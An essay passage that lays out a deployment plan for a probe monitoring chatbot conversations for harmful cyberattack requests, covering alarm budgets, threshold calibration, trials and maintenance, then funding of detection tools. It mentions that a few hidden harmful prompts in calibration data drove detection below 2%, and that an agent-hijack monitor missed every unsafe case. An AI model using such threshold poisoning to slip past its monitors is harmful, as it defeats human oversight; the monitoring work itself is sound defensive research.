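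The next step is to agree on a limit for false alarms. The safety team estimates that one conversation in 2,000 is harmful, or 100 a day, and accepts up to 200 false alarms a day. This allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the probe catches 60% of the harmful conversations at that threshold, reviewers will receive 260 flagged conversations a day, of which 60 will be harmful. They can use their other 40 reviews on conversations that scored just below the threshold, because checking 40 random unflagged conversations a day would reveal a missed harmful one only about once every four months.

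The budget has to apply to whole conversations. As *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* explains, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate at each step will raise a false alarm in 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if the errors are independent. If this probe checked 20 messages per conversation and flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, it would raise almost 4,000 false alarms a day. The researchers avoid this by setting the threshold on the highest score in each conversation.

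They then test the probe on recent real traffic. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than *f*, they need at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

independent harmless conversations. For 0.1%, that is 2,995, and with so few they would have to use the highest score among them as the threshold. With 50,000 conversations they could use the 39th-highest score, which would catch more attacks. They therefore take 50,000 from the previous month, each from a different customer.

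About 25 of these conversations will be harmful, and many of those will rank near the top. Leaving them in would push the threshold too high, so reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring conversations and remove the harmful ones. When Shire and Kim deliberately hid harmful prompts among 1,000 supposedly harmless ones used to reset a threshold, ten were enough to leave the probe catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

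Twenty-five attacks are too few to measure what share the probe catches. The researchers add 300 more. Some come from confirmed cases, but the old filter could find most of those, so security experts write others. The researchers report results separately for long conversations, attacks spread over several messages and disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues similarly tested Google's probes on kinds of material that differed from both the training data and the data used to set thresholds.

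The probe could fail this test despite its excellent AUC. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor for hijacked AI agents had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

If the probe passes, the company runs a four-week trial. It assigns half its customers at random to the probe and half to the old filter, and reviewers read 150 conversations a day from each group. If the earlier test was accurate, the probe should help them find about 30 attacks a day. The researchers decide in advance that the probe must find at least twice as many attacks as the filter.

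The trial also checks whether the score distorts the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers assess settled cases, some without the score, some with it visible from the start and some with it revealed after a first verdict. The researchers then compare how often reviewers are wrong under each condition in the cases where the probe is wrong.

After the trial, reviewers are free to ignore the probe. The company records how many conversations the probe flags and how many of those the reviewers open, and checks both figures after six and twelve months. Clinicians stop responding to tools that appear too often, so Khan, Richardson and colleagues tracked similar figures for a medical tool in *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* (2019).

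The maintenance schedule has three parts:

- Before each model update goes live, the company runs the stored harmless conversations through the new model and resets the threshold. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the false positive rate rose fifteenfold after an update. Here that would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day.
- Every month, it repeats the check on new conversations, because users change even when the model does not.
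- Every three months, it retrains the probe on newly confirmed attacks and false alarms. It tests the new version only on later conversations, and on a set of old cases that the probe should still get right.

One engineer on the safety team owns the probe and has a deputy and a fifth of the working week set aside for it. The owner receives the reviewers' complaints and can change the threshold. The researchers who built the probe would be poor owners unless they joined the company, since they may soon move to another project.

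The owner withdraws the probe and brings back the keyword filter if false alarms stay above 400 a day for two weeks, or if the probe catches fewer than 40% of a fresh set of test attacks. The test attacks are needed because a probe that has stopped working may raise very few alarms, and reviewers could mistake that for a month with few attacks. The owner also switches the probe off if a model update goes live before anyone has reset the threshold.

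### Is this too much to ask of researchers?

Most research grants would not cover this plan. The trial alone needs a month of the reviewers' time and access to private conversations, which a university team is unlikely to have. Solopova acknowledges that repeated testing with users may require longer funding cycles. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* notes that involving patients takes extra time, that two reviews of co-design found mixed and even negative results, and that the cost-effectiveness of co-design is uncertain.

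Researchers can save time by doing the quickest checks first. Asking reviewers what they would do with a score takes an hour or two, and testing a detector on 100 recent files might take a few days. Only a tool that passes these checks needs a trial. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes needed no users, yet it was enough to change the team's priorities.

Academic credit is harder to fix. Researchers can publish a trial even when hardly anyone used the tool, as Mann and colleagues did. But few journals would want a paper about keeping a threshold up to date for three years. That work suits an engineer whose career doesn't depend on publications.

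The most serious objection is that demanding usefulness early could stifle exploratory research. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a paper from 2016, about ten years before they described Google's use of probes in Gemini. In 2016 no chatbot safety teams existed to consult about cyberattack requests, and a funder who insisted on a user trial might have stopped the work. Users also can't always foresee their needs. As late as 2022, many fact-checkers regarded deepfakes as a future problem.

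This is a good reason not to demand finished tools from all researchers, but it is a weaker defence for a project funded on the promise of a tool for newsrooms. Funders could judge exploratory projects by their findings and tool-building projects by whether anyone uses the tools.

### Should a separate body finish the tools?

Researchers could also hand promising methods to an organisation that specialises in turning them into tools. WITNESS does something similar through the Rapid Response Force, whose experts donate their models and time. WITNESS puts their findings into terms that fact-checkers can use, and the experts tell WITNESS when an update changes what their tools can do. This doesn't require a finished product, but it handles only a few cases a month.

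An intermediary doesn't guarantee adoption. No newsroom appears to have adopted IQT Labs' FakeFinder, and Georgetown has not yet fully reopened TrueMedia. AFP and AISI maintained tools that their own staff needed, which gave them an advantage over IQT Labs and Georgetown.

Solopova proposes a larger body, a European Association for Social Media Research, which would give approved researchers shared data and computing power. Researchers from Ukraine and other countries outside the EU could join. This would address the shortage of current data, which Solopova considers the main obstacle to research. But the proposal's main measures of success include the amount of data accessed, the number of publications and the number of people trained, and none of these measures whether fact-checkers use the tools. A funder could also count the fact-checking desks that still use a tool a year after its grant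 ends, and hold back some of the money until then.
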